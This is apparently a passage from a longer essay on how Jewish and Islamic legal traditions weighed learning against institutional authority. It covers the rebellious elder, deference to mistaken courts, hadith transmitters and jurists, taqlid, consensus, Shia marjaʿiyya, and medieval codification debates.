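Deuteronomy 17 tells local judges to take cases that baffle them to "the place that the Lord your God will have chosen", and to follow the verdict they receive there without turning "to the right or to the left". Anyone who defies the verdict must die. The rabbis took this to be about a scholar they called the rebellious elder. In the Mishnah, he and his colleagues take a disagreement through two lower courts in Jerusalem to the high court, which rules against him. He commits no offence if he goes home and teaches what he taught before, but he is liable to execution if he tells people to act on it.

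A student who is not yet qualified to rule is exempt even if he tells people to act. Only a scholar whose directions people might reasonably follow can commit the offence, so learning increases the penalty. His learning does not let him overrule the court, but he does not have to pretend that the court has convinced him. In the terms of modern philosophy, the high court claims practical but not epistemic authority over him.

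The court's power also depended on where it sat, even when its judges' knowledge of the law was unchanged. According to Hadran, a scholar who defied the whole high court while it was at Beit Pagei, outside Jerusalem, was not a rebellious elder, because the verse requires him to "go up to the place". Sefaria's *Sifrei Devarim.154*, from an early rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy, says that the death penalty did not apply to defying the later court at Yavneh.

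Rabbi Joshua, who had refused to listen to the heavenly voice about the oven, later lost a dispute over the calendar, recorded in Mishnah Rosh Hashanah 2:8-9. Months began when witnesses reported seeing the new moon. Two witnesses said they had seen it, but nobody could find it the following night, when it should have been easier to see. Rabban Gamliel accepted their evidence anyway. Rabbi Dosa called them false witnesses, and asked how people can testify that a woman has given birth when the next day her belly is still up to her teeth. Joshua agreed with Dosa. By Joshua's reckoning, the Day of Atonement, when Jews may not work or carry money, would fall a day later than by Gamliel's. Gamliel ordered him to appear on that later day with his staff and his money.

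Akiva found Joshua in distress and argued that a festival falls when the court proclaims it, even if the court has the wrong day, because God speaks in Leviticus of the festivals "which you shall proclaim". Dosa told Joshua that if they questioned Gamliel's court, they would have to question every court since Moses. Joshua took his staff and his money and went to Gamliel. Gamliel stood up, kissed him on the head and welcomed him as his teacher in wisdom and as his student, because Joshua had accepted his words.

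Gamliel was unusually frank in admitting that the wiser man had submitted to him. But the calendar is a special case. If Akiva was right, the court's announcement makes a day the Day of Atonement, much as a football match starts when the referee blows the whistle, even if his watch is slow. Joshua could then carry his money without sinning, although he was right about the moon. A community also has to keep its festivals on the same day. It has much less need to eat the same kinds of fat, the example the rabbis used when they asked about following a mistaken court.

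### Following a court that is wrong

Horayot, the volume that contains the story of Sinai, opens with the case of a court that mistakenly permits something the Torah forbids, such as a certain kind of animal fat. According to the Mishnah, a man who then eats the fat does not have to bring the offering that atones for an unintended sin, because he relied on the court. (The Talmud attributes this exemption to Rabbi Judah and reports that other rabbis disagreed, so even an ordinary person's reliance may not excuse him.) But if one of the judges, or a student qualified to rule, knew the court was wrong and ate the fat anyway, he is liable.

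The Talmud's example of such a student, in Hadran's *Horayot 2*, is Simeon ben Azzai, one of the outstanding scholars of his generation, who was never ordained and held no office. His knowledge gave him no power over other people, but it took away the excuse they had. Rava extended the rule to a student who is learned but not analytical, or analytical but not yet learned, so it covers both the Sinai type and the uprooter of mountains. The Jerusalem Talmud adds that someone who knows one subject thoroughly counts as a ben Azzai for that subject.

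Abaye saw a difficulty, because the offering is for unintended sins and a scholar who knows that the fat is forbidden eats it on purpose. The answer was that the scholar makes a different mistake. He knows the law about fat but defers too much, wrongly believing that the commandment to listen to the sages applies even when he is certain they are wrong.

The Sifre seems to demand that deference. On the words "to the right or to the left", it says that "even if it seems in your eyes" that the judges are calling left "right" and right "left", "listen to them". The Jerusalem Talmud rejects this idea. It says that one might think people must listen to judges who call right "left", but the verse means that they should listen when the judges call right "right" and left "left". In a note to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Horayot.1.1*, the translator calls these opposite teachings, suspects that the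 Sifre's version was directed against the Jerusalem Talmud's, and holds that a Talmud should outrank a commentary.

Drazin suggests that a copyist may have left words out of the Sifre's sentence. If it once began with "You would think" and had a later part that is now missing, it originally agreed with the Jerusalem Talmud. This would conveniently remove the conflict between the two texts, but it is a guess.

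Others rely on the word "seems", which Daf Notes (2006) uses to limit the Sifre to a person who thinks, rather than knows, that the judges are wrong. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, similarly wrote that the dissenter should assume the judges are right because God protects them from error. Even without divine protection, this is sensible advice for most people who disagree with a bench of experts. But being mistakenly certain feels the same as knowing, and Nachmanides himself was writing about a person to whom the judges' error is as clear as the difference between his right hand and his left.

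He also argued, according to OU Torah's *Right and Left*, that God gave the Torah on the understanding that the high court would interpret it, even if it erred. Like Gamliel when he banned Eliezer, he reasoned that disputes would otherwise multiply. Rabbenu Nissim, whose view of the oven was similar, added that the best judges will be right most of the time. He compared the duty to obey them to digestion, which keeps people alive although it occasionally harms them. The *Sefer HaChinuch*, an anonymous medieval work on the commandments, takes the same position in a passage quoted in Sicha Conversation's *Neither Right Nor Left* (2011). These are good reasons to obey a fallible court, but they make the rule in Horayot harder to understand, because if ben Azzai had a duty to follow the court's error, it is not clear what he was atoning for.

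Abravanel avoided the conflict by reading the Sifre as concerning only cases where the high court deliberately departs from a general rule because the rule would work badly. For example, the Torah's standards of proof for murder are so strict that a court which never relaxed them would let murderers go free. When the court convicts in such a case, it calls "left" "right" only by the standard of the general rule. This reading is coherent, but nothing in the Sifre suggests it.

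Torah In Motion's *Horayot 2* distinguishes what a scholar tells other people to do from what he does himself. The rebellious elder undermines the court by directing others against it, whereas Ben Azzai would not undermine it by quietly declining to eat the fat. This distinction fits the texts better than the other proposals, partly because the rulings in Horayot are permissions, and a person can decline a permission without disobeying anyone. It works less well when the court orders something. Joshua could not have stayed at home on his own Day of Atonement without defying Gamliel, and Nachmanides imagined a man whom the court requires to kill someone he believes innocent. Abraham, in *A Commandment to Listen to the Sages*, goes further, holding that in principle nobody has to follow a ruling he knows is mistaken.

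Nachmanides proposed another solution in his notes on Maimonides' list of the commandments. A scholar who thinks the high court has wrongly permitted something must not rely on the permission and must argue his case before the court. If the majority hears him out and rejects his argument, he has to accept its ruling, even in his own conduct. On this reading, Ben Azzai was at fault because he ate before arguing his case, whereas the rebellious elder had argued and lost. The court therefore earns the scholar's obedience partly by listening to him, and a scholar it has not heard is still responsible for acting on what he knows.

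## Islamic law from the early jurists to the modern period

Early Islam had a counterpart to the Babylonian reciters. Thousands of people collected hadith, or reports about Muhammad, and passed them on with the names of everyone who had handed them down. In one well-known report, Muhammad prayed for anyone who heard his words, memorised them and passed them on. He added that many people carry legal knowledge to someone who understands it better, and that many who carry it are not jurists.

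This is kinder than what the rabbis said about their reciters. The carrier is blessed and has the useful job of delivering the words intact. According to the report, someone who receives a text at second hand may also understand it better than the person who first heard it, an idea that suited jurists who lived generations after the Prophet.

### Pharmacists and physicians

The most quoted comparison between hadith scholars and jurists comes from al-A'mash, who taught in the Iraqi city of Kufa and died around 765. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Aʿmaš*, people corrected their copies of the Quran from his recitation, and he was one of the first scholars to assess which hadith transmitters could be trusted. In a story translated in Abu Amina Elias' *A’mash on Hadith* (2019), al-A'mash put some legal questions to his student Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school of law, and then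 asked where he had found the answers. Abu Hanifa replied that he had got them from hadiths al-A'mash had taught him, and al-A'mash said, "You are the doctors and we are the pharmacists."

*'Ey Fakihler Zümresi! Sizler Tabipsiniz, Bizler ise Eczacıyız!' Sözünün Tespiti* (Şahyar, 2015) collects other versions. In one, al-A'mash is ill and making a bequest to his son. Abu Hanifa tells him he can't, because al-A'mash himself had taught that the Prophet allowed no bequest to an heir. In a related story, al-A'mash tells Abu Hanifa's student Abu Yusuf that he had memorised a hadith before Abu Yusuf's parents met, but had not known what it meant until that day.

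Şahyar argues that al-A'mash was praising a gifted student, not belittling hadith transmitters, and that jurists began to use the remark as an insult only in the last century. He is probably right about what al-A'mash meant. Al-A'mash was known as an expert on inheritance, so it would be odd for him to forget a basic rule about heirs. The version with the bequest comes from a Hanafi jurist who wrote about four centuries later and had a reason to make Abu Hanifa look good. But comparisons to pharmacists were not always flattering. Abu Yusuf likened a fellow jurist to a pharmacist who gives a constipating drug to a customer who asked for a laxative.

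In the comparison, jurists and hadith transmitters depend on each other. Abu Hanifa could not have answered without al-A'mash's hadiths, and al-A'mash had known those hadiths for years without noticing that they contained the answers.

### Teachers, books and licences

Scholars distrusted people who had learned only from books. A common saying was that students should not take the Quran from someone who had learned it from a written copy, or other knowledge from someone who had learned it from pages. One reason was that early Arabic writing left out most vowels and often the dots that tell similar letters apart, so a reader who had never heard a text read aloud could easily misread it. The standard example is Ibn Lahi'a, an Egyptian judge of the eighth century, who took a report from a book without hearing it from a teacher. The report said that the Prophet had partitioned off a space in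 the mosque. Ibn Lahi'a misread one letter and told people that the Prophet had undergone cupping, a treatment that draws blood, in the mosque.

The ijaza was a licence that a teacher gave to a student in person. Some licences allowed the student to transmit a particular book, and listed the teachers who linked him to its author. Others allowed him to teach law and give fatwas. Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, reportedly said that he gave no fatwas until seventy scholars had testified that he was fit to do so.

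A licence to transmit was weak evidence of understanding. Scholars gave such licences to people they had never met, and even to small children, because a child who lived to old age would give later students a shorter chain of transmission back to the author. A licence to give fatwas meant more, since the teacher staked his own reputation on the student's judgement. Unlike ancient Jewish ordination, however, it did not create a legal power. It was closer to the later semikhah that Isserles described, which serves as public notice that a student is ready to give rulings.

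### What a jurist had to know

Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's own effort to derive a ruling from the sources, and a jurist who can do it is a mujtahid. In *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, Hallaq (1984) reviews the qualifications that legal theorists required. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044) required a thorough grasp of the Quran, the hadith, Arabic and, above all, analogy, which extends a known ruling to a new case that shares its cause. He also required familiarity with local custom, because a jurist has to fit God's law to the needs of human life.

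Al-Ghazali, a theologian of the next generation, did not require a mujtahid to memorise much text. A mujtahid had to know the roughly 500 Quranic verses that bear on law, but not by heart, and he could look up hadith in a reliable copy of a standard collection. He also had to know how to derive a ruling from a text, and he had to check that his conclusion did not contradict a settled rule. Someone who ruled in only one area needed only the knowledge that area required. For example, a jurist with limited knowledge of hadith could still rule on alcohol, because those cases depend mostly on the Quran and on analogy.

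Someone is said to have asked Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the ninth-century founder of the Hanbali school, whether a man who had memorised 100,000 hadiths was a jurist. He said no, and gave the same answer for 200,000 and 300,000. At 400,000 he made a gesture that seemed to mean "perhaps". In another version, he said no to every figure below 500,000, and at 500,000 said he hoped so. These figures count each chain of transmitters separately, so the number of different sayings was far smaller, but few people could have met even that standard. When a later Hanbali, Ibn Shaqilla, repeated the story in a mosque in Baghdad, a listener asked whether he knew that many himself. He said he did not, but he gave fatwas according to the view of a man who did.

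The demand made some sense, because a scholar who has heard the same report through ten chains of transmission can notice when one version is missing a word, and a scholar who knows few hadiths may base a ruling on one that the Prophet later replaced. But Ibn Hanbal's prodigious memory was not enough for everyone to accept him as a jurist. The historian and jurist al-Tabari denied that Ibn Hanbal was one, and left his opinions out of a book on jurists' disagreements. According to Hallaq, Ibn Hanbal left answers to his students' questions but no legal system, and later scholars built the school that carries his name.

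Other writers required practical experience. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, quoted al-Juwayni, al-Ghazali's teacher, as saying that even a skilled legal theorist may not give fatwas without practical expertise, because he may not understand what has happened in the case. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) cites this opinion when comparing language models with the traditional ranks of jurist. Rashbam had a similar worry about the student who watches his teacher decide a case but does not know all the facts. The need to understand the facts also gives the questioner some responsibility, since, as *The Scope of Taqlid* points out, how precisely a layperson describes the situation affects how the mufti approaches it.

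A mufti also had to know when to decline to answer. One witness saw Malik take forty-eight questions and say "I do not know" to thirty-two of them. In another report, a man travelled for six months to bring Malik a question from his people. Malik said that he could not answer it well, and when the man asked what he should tell them at home, Malik told him to say just that. According to an earlier saying, which al-A'mash helped to transmit, anyone who answers every question people ask him is mad. A colleague who heard it from al-A'mash reportedly said that he would have given far fewer fatwas if he had heard it sooner.

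Malik's admirers preserved these stories, and the numbers in them may be too neat, but they chose to praise him for this. Malik had compiled one of the earliest surviving books of Islamic law, so he did not lack texts. He seems to have thought that a jurist could know a great deal about a subject and still not know enough to tell someone else what to do.

### Scholars who had memorised their school

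By the eleventh century most Sunni jurists worked within one of the schools, and a student could now memorise the opinions of the school's founder as well as the hadith. The old question about reciters therefore also applied to people who had memorised those opinions. Someone asked Ibn Rushd (d. 1126), a Spanish jurist and the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes, whether the rulings of unqualified judges were valid. *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* (Fadel, 2023) describes his reply.

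Ibn Rushd sorted the Maliki jurists of his day by what they could do with the opinions they knew. Some had memorised what Malik and his followers said without understanding it deeply, so they could not tell a sound opinion from an unsound one. He barred them from giving fatwas. Where there was no mufti to ask, they could follow the memorised opinions themselves or repeat them to others. Someone who asked them was then following Malik, and the memoriser was only a messenger. Jurists who understood why the opinions were sound could give fatwas on questions the school had already answered. Only those who had also mastered legal method could answer new ones.

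Al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist in thirteenth-century Egypt, warned that a beginner who had read only the school's introductory books could not tell whether a more advanced book restricted a rule that looked general in his own. Al-Qarafi therefore let him answer only when his book dealt with the exact case in front of him. Ibn al-Salah, a Shafi'i jurist of the same century, also let such a person draw obvious analogies, such as applying a rule about a male slave to a female one.

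Al-Qarafi's argument is partly about how much someone has read, since a person who had read every advanced book would not make the beginner's mistake. But Ibn al-Salah gave an example of a mistake that more reading might not prevent. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of his school, had told his followers to abandon his opinion if they found that it contradicted the Prophet's practice. Some followers did, including his student Ibn Abi al-Jarud, who followed a hadith that al-Shafi'i had deliberately set aside. Al-Shafi'i knew that the hadith's chain of transmission was sound, but he also knew of an obstacle to applying it that his student had missed. Finding a text that contradicts an expert therefore does not show that the expert overlooked it. For this reason, Ibn al-Salah let only the highest rank of jurist overrule the school on the strength of a hadith, though others could follow the hadith if an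 independent jurist had already done so.

Hallaq mentions a less cautious jurist, al-Dariki, a tenth-century Shafi'i who often thought for a long time and then ruled against both al-Shafi'i and Abu Hanifa. When people objected, he recited a hadith with its chain of transmitters and said it was better to follow that.

### Consensus

Jurists agreed that most of their conclusions were only probable. According to Fadel, consensus (ijma) was the one way in legal theory to turn a probable interpretation into a certain rule. Its supporters had to explain why people who might each be wrong could not be wrong when they agreed.

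Jurists who defended the doctrine of consensus cited a verse of the Quran (4:115) that threatens anyone who opposes the Messenger and follows a path other than that of the believers. The verse may only be about people who abandon Islam, and al-Ghazali did not think it settled the matter. He relied more on hadiths in which the Prophet says that his community will not agree on an error. Each of these came through too few transmitters to be certain, which is a problem for a doctrine that is supposed to produce certainty. Al-Ghazali answered that many different reports with the same gist can together establish it with certainty, much as many separate stories can convince us that a man was brave even if we doubt each of them. This is reasonable, but it requires the reports to be independent, and jurists who already believed in consensus had a motive to pass them on. His argument is still a stronger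 foundation than the three words that Rabbi Jeremiah took from Exodus.

Jurists also disagreed about whose agreement counted toward a consensus. Malik gave special weight to the practice of Medina, where the Prophet had lived. The Zahiris, who read the texts literally and rejected analogy, accepted only the consensus of the Prophet's companions. Most other Sunnis counted all the qualified jurists of a generation and left out laypeople. Over time they left out the Zahiris too. Hallaq reports that by the tenth and eleventh centuries, writers on legal disagreements ignored Zahiri opinions when working out whether a consensus existed. By deciding who counted as a jurist, the majority could exclude people who disagreed and reach consensus more easily.

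Showing that a consensus had occurred was harder still. Qualified jurists lived from Spain to Central Asia, and no body called them together to vote. Ibn Hanbal said that anyone who claimed a consensus was a liar, because people might have disagreed without the claimant hearing of it. In his view, a jurist should say only that he knew of no disagreement. Some jurists counted silence as agreement when an opinion had spread and nobody had objected, but a scholar might keep quiet because he was afraid or still thinking. Others would not treat a consensus as final until everyone who had taken part was dead, since any of them might change his mind.

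Consensus was therefore more useful for ruling out answers than for choosing between them. If earlier jurists had offered two answers to a question, many later jurists thought it was too late to propose a third, but both of the original answers remained open.

### Two rewards and one

A famous hadith seems to imply that when two jurists disagree, one of them must be wrong, because it rewards an honest mistake but still counts it as a mistake. In the version quoted in SeekersGuidance's *Whom Should We Follow Amid Juristic Differences?*, a judge who strives to reach a decision and gets it right has two rewards, and "if he errs, he will have one reward".

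Several leading theorists nevertheless held that every qualified jurist is correct where no text settles the question. Al-Baqillani and al-Ghazali held that God has not fixed an answer to such questions in advance and requires each jurist to follow his own best judgement. They then had to explain how a judge could err. One answer was that he might be wrong about the facts, such as by awarding a camel to someone who doesn't own it. Others, including al-Amidi and al-Shatibi, thought that only one jurist could be right. The hadith fits their view more naturally, since it mentions the judge's effort to reach a decision and doesn't distinguish between law and fact.

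Fadel notes that the dispute made little practical difference, because even those who believed in a single right answer admitted that nobody could be sure who had it. But it does affect people's reasons for deferring. If there is one right answer, a more learned jurist is more likely to find it, which is a reason to ask him. If every qualified jurist is right, the most learned one is no more likely to be right than the others, and learning matters only for becoming qualified. Al-Ghazali thought all the jurists were right but still wanted laypeople to follow the best one.

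### Dreams of the Prophet

Muslims believe that prophecy ended with Muhammad's death in 632, but asking him in a dream seemed to be one way of finding out who was right. According to a widely accepted hadith, anyone who sees the Prophet in a dream has truly seen him, because Satan cannot take his form.

Al-Nawawi accepted the hadith that whoever sees the Prophet in a dream has truly seen him, but he did not let dreams change the law. In his example, nobody has seen the new moon, and that night a man dreams that the Prophet tells him Ramadan begins tomorrow. The man does not have to fast. Al-Nawawi reasoned that jurists accept a report only from a transmitter who was awake, attentive and able to remember accurately, and a sleeping man is none of these. If the Prophet in the dream recommends something that the law already recommends, the dreamer may do it.

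The rule about evidence lets al-Nawawi avoid the problem that Rabbenu Nissim faced over the rabbis' refusal of miracles. The vision may be genuine, but the dreamer cannot be trusted to report it, so nobody has to reject words they know come from the Prophet. Although al-Nawawi did not need to mention it, the rule also prevents people from winning arguments by claiming dreams that no opponent can check.

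### What taqlid asks of a layperson

Most people are not jurists and rely on taqlid, which means following a jurist's ruling without examining the evidence for it. Sunni theorists found this slightly embarrassing. Most forbade taqlid about the basic truths of religion, which they thought any sane adult could work out, and some theologians in Baghdad wanted to forbid it in law as well. The usual reply was that not everyone could train as a jurist, because people were needed to grow food.

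Al-Ghazali argued that a layperson who follows a jurist is not really following blindly. He compared the layperson to a judge who accepts the testimony of upright witnesses. The witnesses might be lying, but the judge has good grounds for the rule that he should accept their testimony. Likewise, a layperson has proof that he should follow jurists, even if a particular jurist is wrong. In the language of modern philosophy, he has a reason to defer without knowing the reasons for the ruling.

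The duty to defer applied only to people who could not work out the answer themselves. Many theorists told a mujtahid not to adopt another mujtahid's conclusion, even if the other was more famous. Al-Qarafi wanted him to reconsider his own earlier conclusions each time a question came up again, because he might have learned something since.

A layperson had to choose a jurist without knowing enough law to assess his opinions. According to Fadel, most theorists let him assume that a man was probably a jurist if he gave fatwas openly, people sought them out and nobody challenged his credentials. When two such men disagreed, al-Qarafi and his teacher let the layperson follow either opinion, provided it was legally valid, meaning that it would survive if a judge ruled on it. Al-Ghazali and the fourteenth-century Spanish jurist al-Shatibi thought this would let people do whatever they liked, because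 on almost any disputed question some jurist had taken the permissive view. They told the layperson to follow whichever jurist he believed was more learned and more pious. If he honestly could not tell, he was free of any duty on that question.

Al-Shatibi argued that someone who asks one mufti and never hears of any disagreement is obeying that mufti's honest attempt to find out what God wants. Someone who knows of two conflicting opinions and picks the more convenient one is following his own wishes and has not deferred to anyone, even if he ends up with the same answer.

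Fadel finds both positions unsatisfactory because they treat the problem as one about knowledge. He instead sees taqlid as a relationship of trust, in which a layperson gives up some independence for his own good reasons, and only to someone who morally deserves it. Laypeople then keep jurists honest by withdrawing their trust from bad ones. This view explains why piety mattered as much as learning, but keeping jurists honest is a lot to expect of people who cannot tell whether a ruling is any good.

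### The mufti advises and the judge decides

Al-Qarafi explained why a mufti's fatwa is advisory but a qadi's judgment is binding. He compared the mufti to a judge's interpreter, who tells people what someone else has said, and the qadi to the judge's deputy, who makes his own decisions. The mufti reports what he believes God's law to be, while the qadi makes one permissible view binding on the parties to the case.

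Hanafi jurists generally allow a woman to marry without her guardian's consent, and Maliki jurists do not. If a Hanafi judge upholds such a marriage, a Maliki mufti must treat the couple as married, although he can go on teaching that such marriages are invalid. Al-Ghazali gave the example of a man who marries on the advice of a mujtahid who thinks the marriage lawful. If the mujtahid later changes his mind, the man must leave his wife, unless a judge has upheld the marriage.

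Al-Qarafi limited a judge's power to disputes about worldly interests, and thought it absurd for a judge to rule on a question of legal theory. A judge could decide who owned a house, but could not dictate how jurists interpreted the Quran. Other judges could also overturn a ruling that contradicted a clear text or a consensus.

Being appointed a judge did not make up for ignorance either. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Subki ranked the theorist below the mufti, who also has to understand the circumstances of a case. He ranked the judge highest, because a judge needs the mufti's skills and must also know procedure. Judges often fell short of this standard. Ibn Rushd ruled that a judge who could not derive new rules had to apply an existing one or wait for a qualified jurist's fatwa. If he went ahead on his own, his judgment was suspended until someone had reviewed it. Later Maliki writers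 called such judges ignorant.

### Did ijtihad end?

For much of the twentieth century, Western historians believed that Sunni jurists had stopped thinking for themselves around the year 900. Joseph Schacht, the most influential of them, wrote that jurists had gradually come to agree that all the essential questions were settled and that nobody was still qualified to reason independently. Historians called this the closing of the gate of ijtihad.

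Hallaq attacked almost every part of this account. The qualifications were attainable, as al-Ghazali's list shows. Jurists went on reaching new conclusions, though they often credited them to the founder of their school, which got the conclusions accepted sooner. No writer before about 1100 mentioned a closed gate. When the phrase did appear, jurists argued about what it meant and whether it was true, and the Hanbalis insisted that there must always be mujtahids. Jurists therefore never reached the consensus that Schacht described, which would also have been odd, since only mujtahids could have formed it.

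Vogel, in *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad*, likewise calls the old idea exaggerated. Hallaq's evidence against a formal closure is strong, but it doesn't explain why, by his own account, nobody founded a lasting new school after the tenth century. Islamic Law Blog's *Scholarship in Plain English* (2017) reports that scholars still disagree about whether ijtihad died out completely, and that taqlid became and remains the dominant way of reasoning.

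Fadel thinks that historians on both sides wrongly assumed that taqlid was a failure to do something better. If every judge reasons independently, nobody can know in advance whether a contract will hold, and the husband in al-Ghazali's example may lose his wife because of a change of opinion. In a lecture summarised in the Program in Islamic Law's *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021), Fadel argued that a society whose jurists were all mujtahids would have no positive law, meaning no settled rules for people to rely on. Taqlid supplied those rules. From the thirteenth century, Maliki jurists wrote short handbooks that gave the school's rule on each question, usually the last opinion they believed Malik had held. The best jurists could still depart from a rule if they explained why. Fadel calls the result a "codified common law".

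On Fadel's account, ordinary judges deferred to dead jurists partly because a dead jurist's opinions could no longer change. The argument for following Malik therefore does not depend on Malik having been right, or even wiser than anyone alive. This explains why clever people defended such deference, known as taqlid, for so long. Fadel draws mainly on Maliki sources and on what jurists said courts should do, so his account is more secure as an explanation of the theory than of what happened in every courtroom.

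In the eleventh century, al-Juwayni worried about what would happen if the jurists disappeared. He imagined an age in which the founders of the schools had no successors, students were satisfied with superficial learning, and nothing remained of the scholars "but their books". He thought his own time was close to having only people who passed on earlier jurists' opinions, but was not quite there. He believed that losing the jurists would be a disaster even though the books they left behind were good.

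### The most learned living jurist

The Twelver Shia gave learning much more direct authority. They believe that God guided the community after Muhammad through twelve infallible imams, and that the last went into hiding in 874 and is still alive. Until he returns, believers have the imams' recorded sayings but no infallible person to explain them.

In the early seventeenth century, Muhammad Amin Astarabadi argued that the imams' recorded sayings were enough to determine the law. His followers, the Akhbaris, took their name from *akhbar*, the word for reports. They thought a scholar could teach people what the imams had said, but that his own reasoning had no authority and nobody should defer to him (*taqlid*). The rival Usulis replied that the reports conflict, that some are unreliable, and that someone has to work out how they apply to new cases. According to Search for Beauty's *The Islamic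 Legal Tradition* (2012), Shia theory includes reason among the sources of law, whereas most Sunnis include analogy instead.

The jurists (Usulis) defeated the transmitters (Akhbaris) in the late eighteenth century under Muhammad Baqir Bihbahani, who taught in Karbala in Iraq. He won many of the arguments, but he also declared the Akhbaris unbelievers and reportedly went about with armed men.

Under the Usuli system, a believer who is not a mujtahid must either follow one or act cautiously enough to satisfy every serious opinion. Most Usuli jurists add that where mujtahids disagree, he must follow the most learned. Muhammad Kazim Yazdi, whose early twentieth-century handbook became a standard, defined the most learned as the person best at deriving rulings, who best knows the rules and sources, is most familiar with similar cases and reports, and understands the reports best. Knowledge of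 the texts counts mainly as part of that skill. Laypeople can identify the most learned mujtahid from their own knowledge, the word of two trustworthy experts, or a reputation strong enough to leave no doubt. Experts often disagree about who he is, so several jurists may have large followings at once.

This is the closest any of these legal traditions comes to making superior knowledge the basis of authority. But Yazdi also requires the jurist to be an upright man of legitimate birth, and legitimate birth has nothing to do with how well he reads.

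The jurist must usually also be alive when a believer first follows him. If he dies, many jurists let existing followers keep to his rulings, but only with a living jurist's permission. In the Sunni arrangement that Fadel describes, by contrast, the authorities are useful because they are dead. The Shia requirement is hard to explain by knowledge alone, since a jurist's death does not make the answer he gave last year any less informed. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, a leading jurist in Najaf in the twentieth century, argued that if believers had to follow the most learned jurist and could choose from the dead, they might all have to follow one man for the rest of history, which he thought no Shia could accept. Requiring a living jurist passes authority from one generation to the next, even if the best jurist of all died centuries ago.

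Usulis often defend taqlid by comparing the jurist to a doctor, as al-A'mash had done. Iqra Online's *Taqlid Is Following a Jurist Like Consulting a Physician* sets out some objections to this comparison. Critics say that a doctor charges for a consultation but makes no further claim on the patient's wealth, whereas following a jurist also involves him in the believer's financial obligations. They also say that a good doctor answers questions and explains the treatment, while jurists do not. A jurist could meet the second objection by explaining more. The first is harder to answer, because trusting a doctor's diagnosis does not give a patient a reason to let the doctor have a say over her money.

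## Codes, printing and searchable databases: what happened when the texts became easier to consult

Al-Juwayni feared a time when the jurists' books would survive but there would be no jurists left. Joseph ibn Migash (1077–1141), a generation or two later, headed the Talmudic academy at Lucena in Spain and, according to Posen Library's *Joseph Ibn Migash*, taught Maimonides' father. Somebody wrote to him about a man who was answering people's questions using responsa by the Geonim, who headed the Babylonian academies from about the seventh century to the eleventh. The man had read many of these responsa, but he had never studied law with a teacher and could not trace a rule to its source in the Talmud.

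The questioner plainly expected ibn Migash to forbid this. His letter, translated in *The Interconnectedness of Halakha, Philosophy, and Education* (Guttel, 2018), lists what could go wrong. Copyists had garbled the older responsa, and some carried the wrong author's name. The man could not tell whether a Gaon had changed his mind or whether later scholars had disagreed with the Gaon's ruling. He followed different authorities on similar questions. People also accused him of many sins.

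Ibn Migash replied that this man was fitter to rule than many of the recognised authorities of the day. He thought nobody alive knew the Talmud well enough to rule from it alone. He had seen people give rulings they thought were as clear as daylight, when they had missed a slight difference between the case in the Talmud and the case in front of them. He thought it better to rely on the Geonim without understanding the Talmud than to rely on oneself and misunderstand it. He said the community should look into the man's sins before making him a permanent judge, but nobody should stop him from judging a case if the parties had chosen him. Guttel takes ibn Migash to have required that the man at least fear God, but the rule for a judge chosen by the parties is looser than that.

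This is a strong argument against overconfident scholars, but a weaker one for the man with the books. He too has to decide whether a case is the same as one a Gaon answered, and a slight difference can mislead him just as easily. Ibn Migash added that such a man does no wrong even if he reasons badly from a Geonic ruling, because he started from a sound source, though his good source does not help the people who follow his bad reasoning.

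### Maimonides' code and Asher ben Jehiel's objection

While the Sanhedrin sat, its rulings were law because it had made them. *Codifying Jewish Law* explains that once the Sanhedrin was gone, a scholar who wanted others to accept his view had to show that it was the best reading of the Talmud. The Talmud leaves many disputes open and does not mention many later problems, so scholars in different countries gave different answers. No court could choose between them, but a code offered one answer to each question.

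Maimonides spent about ten years on his code, the Mishneh Torah. He sorted the whole of Jewish law into fourteen books and about 15,000 paragraphs, and generally left out the Talmudic sources, the names of earlier scholars and the opinions he rejected. He told readers that if they read the Bible and then his book, they would need no other. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law*, he defended leaving out the names as an answer to the Karaites, Jews who rejected the oral law and accused the rabbis of relying on the word of individuals. He admitted that he should have listed his sources in a separate book, but he never wrote it. Contrary to his intention, other scholars then wrote hundreds of books tracing his sources and arguing about them.

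About a century after Maimonides, Asher ben Jehiel, a German rabbi who had moved to Spain, reviewed the decision of a judge who had relied on a rule in the code. The rule's source in the Talmud showed that the judge had misunderstood it. Asher concluded that anyone who rules from Maimonides without knowing the rules' sources in the Talmud will make mistakes, and that nobody should trust such a judge unless he finds support in the Talmud. In his responsum on the case, Asher also quoted a scholar in Barcelona who knew three of the six parts of the Talmudic literature. The scholar said that he understood Maimonides on those parts but not at all on the others, and inferred that people who had not studied the Talmud understood none of the code, although they thought they did.

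Ibn Migash and Asher both worried about the judge who does not realise how little he understands, but they disagreed about which text was more dangerous for him to use. Ibn Migash thought that short, orderly rulings left less room for error than the Talmud did. Asher thought that a judge relying on a short ruling would not notice his error, because a clear sentence does not show the reader which cases its author had in mind.

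They also disagreed about whether anyone could still rule from the Talmud. Asher held that whatever the Talmud had not settled was open to argument, even against the Geonim. A judge who had overlooked an earlier ruling had to retract if he agreed with it once he saw it, but his decision stood if he disagreed and had proofs that the scholars of his own time accepted. Washofsky, in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, describes the test as agreement with the Talmudic sources, not with earlier rulings. But according to Abraham, in *Topics in Halakhic Thought*, Asher also ruled that a judge who finds two great authorities in disagreement may choose between them only if he is learned enough to do so by clear proofs.

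Ibn Migash would therefore let a judge who cannot assess the sources copy earlier rulings, while Asher holds that such a person should not be judging. Asher's rule seems better in a town that has a more learned judge. In a town without one, somebody still has to answer legal questions, and ibn Migash's rule at least keeps that person from inventing the law.

### The attempt to renew ordination

People could find answers in a code without going to a court, but only ordained judges could impose certain penalties. In 1538 the scholars of Safed, a town in Galilee where many Jews had settled after their expulsion from Spain, tried to revive the ancient ordination. About twenty-five of them signed a letter ordaining Jacob Berab, whom they called the wisest among them.

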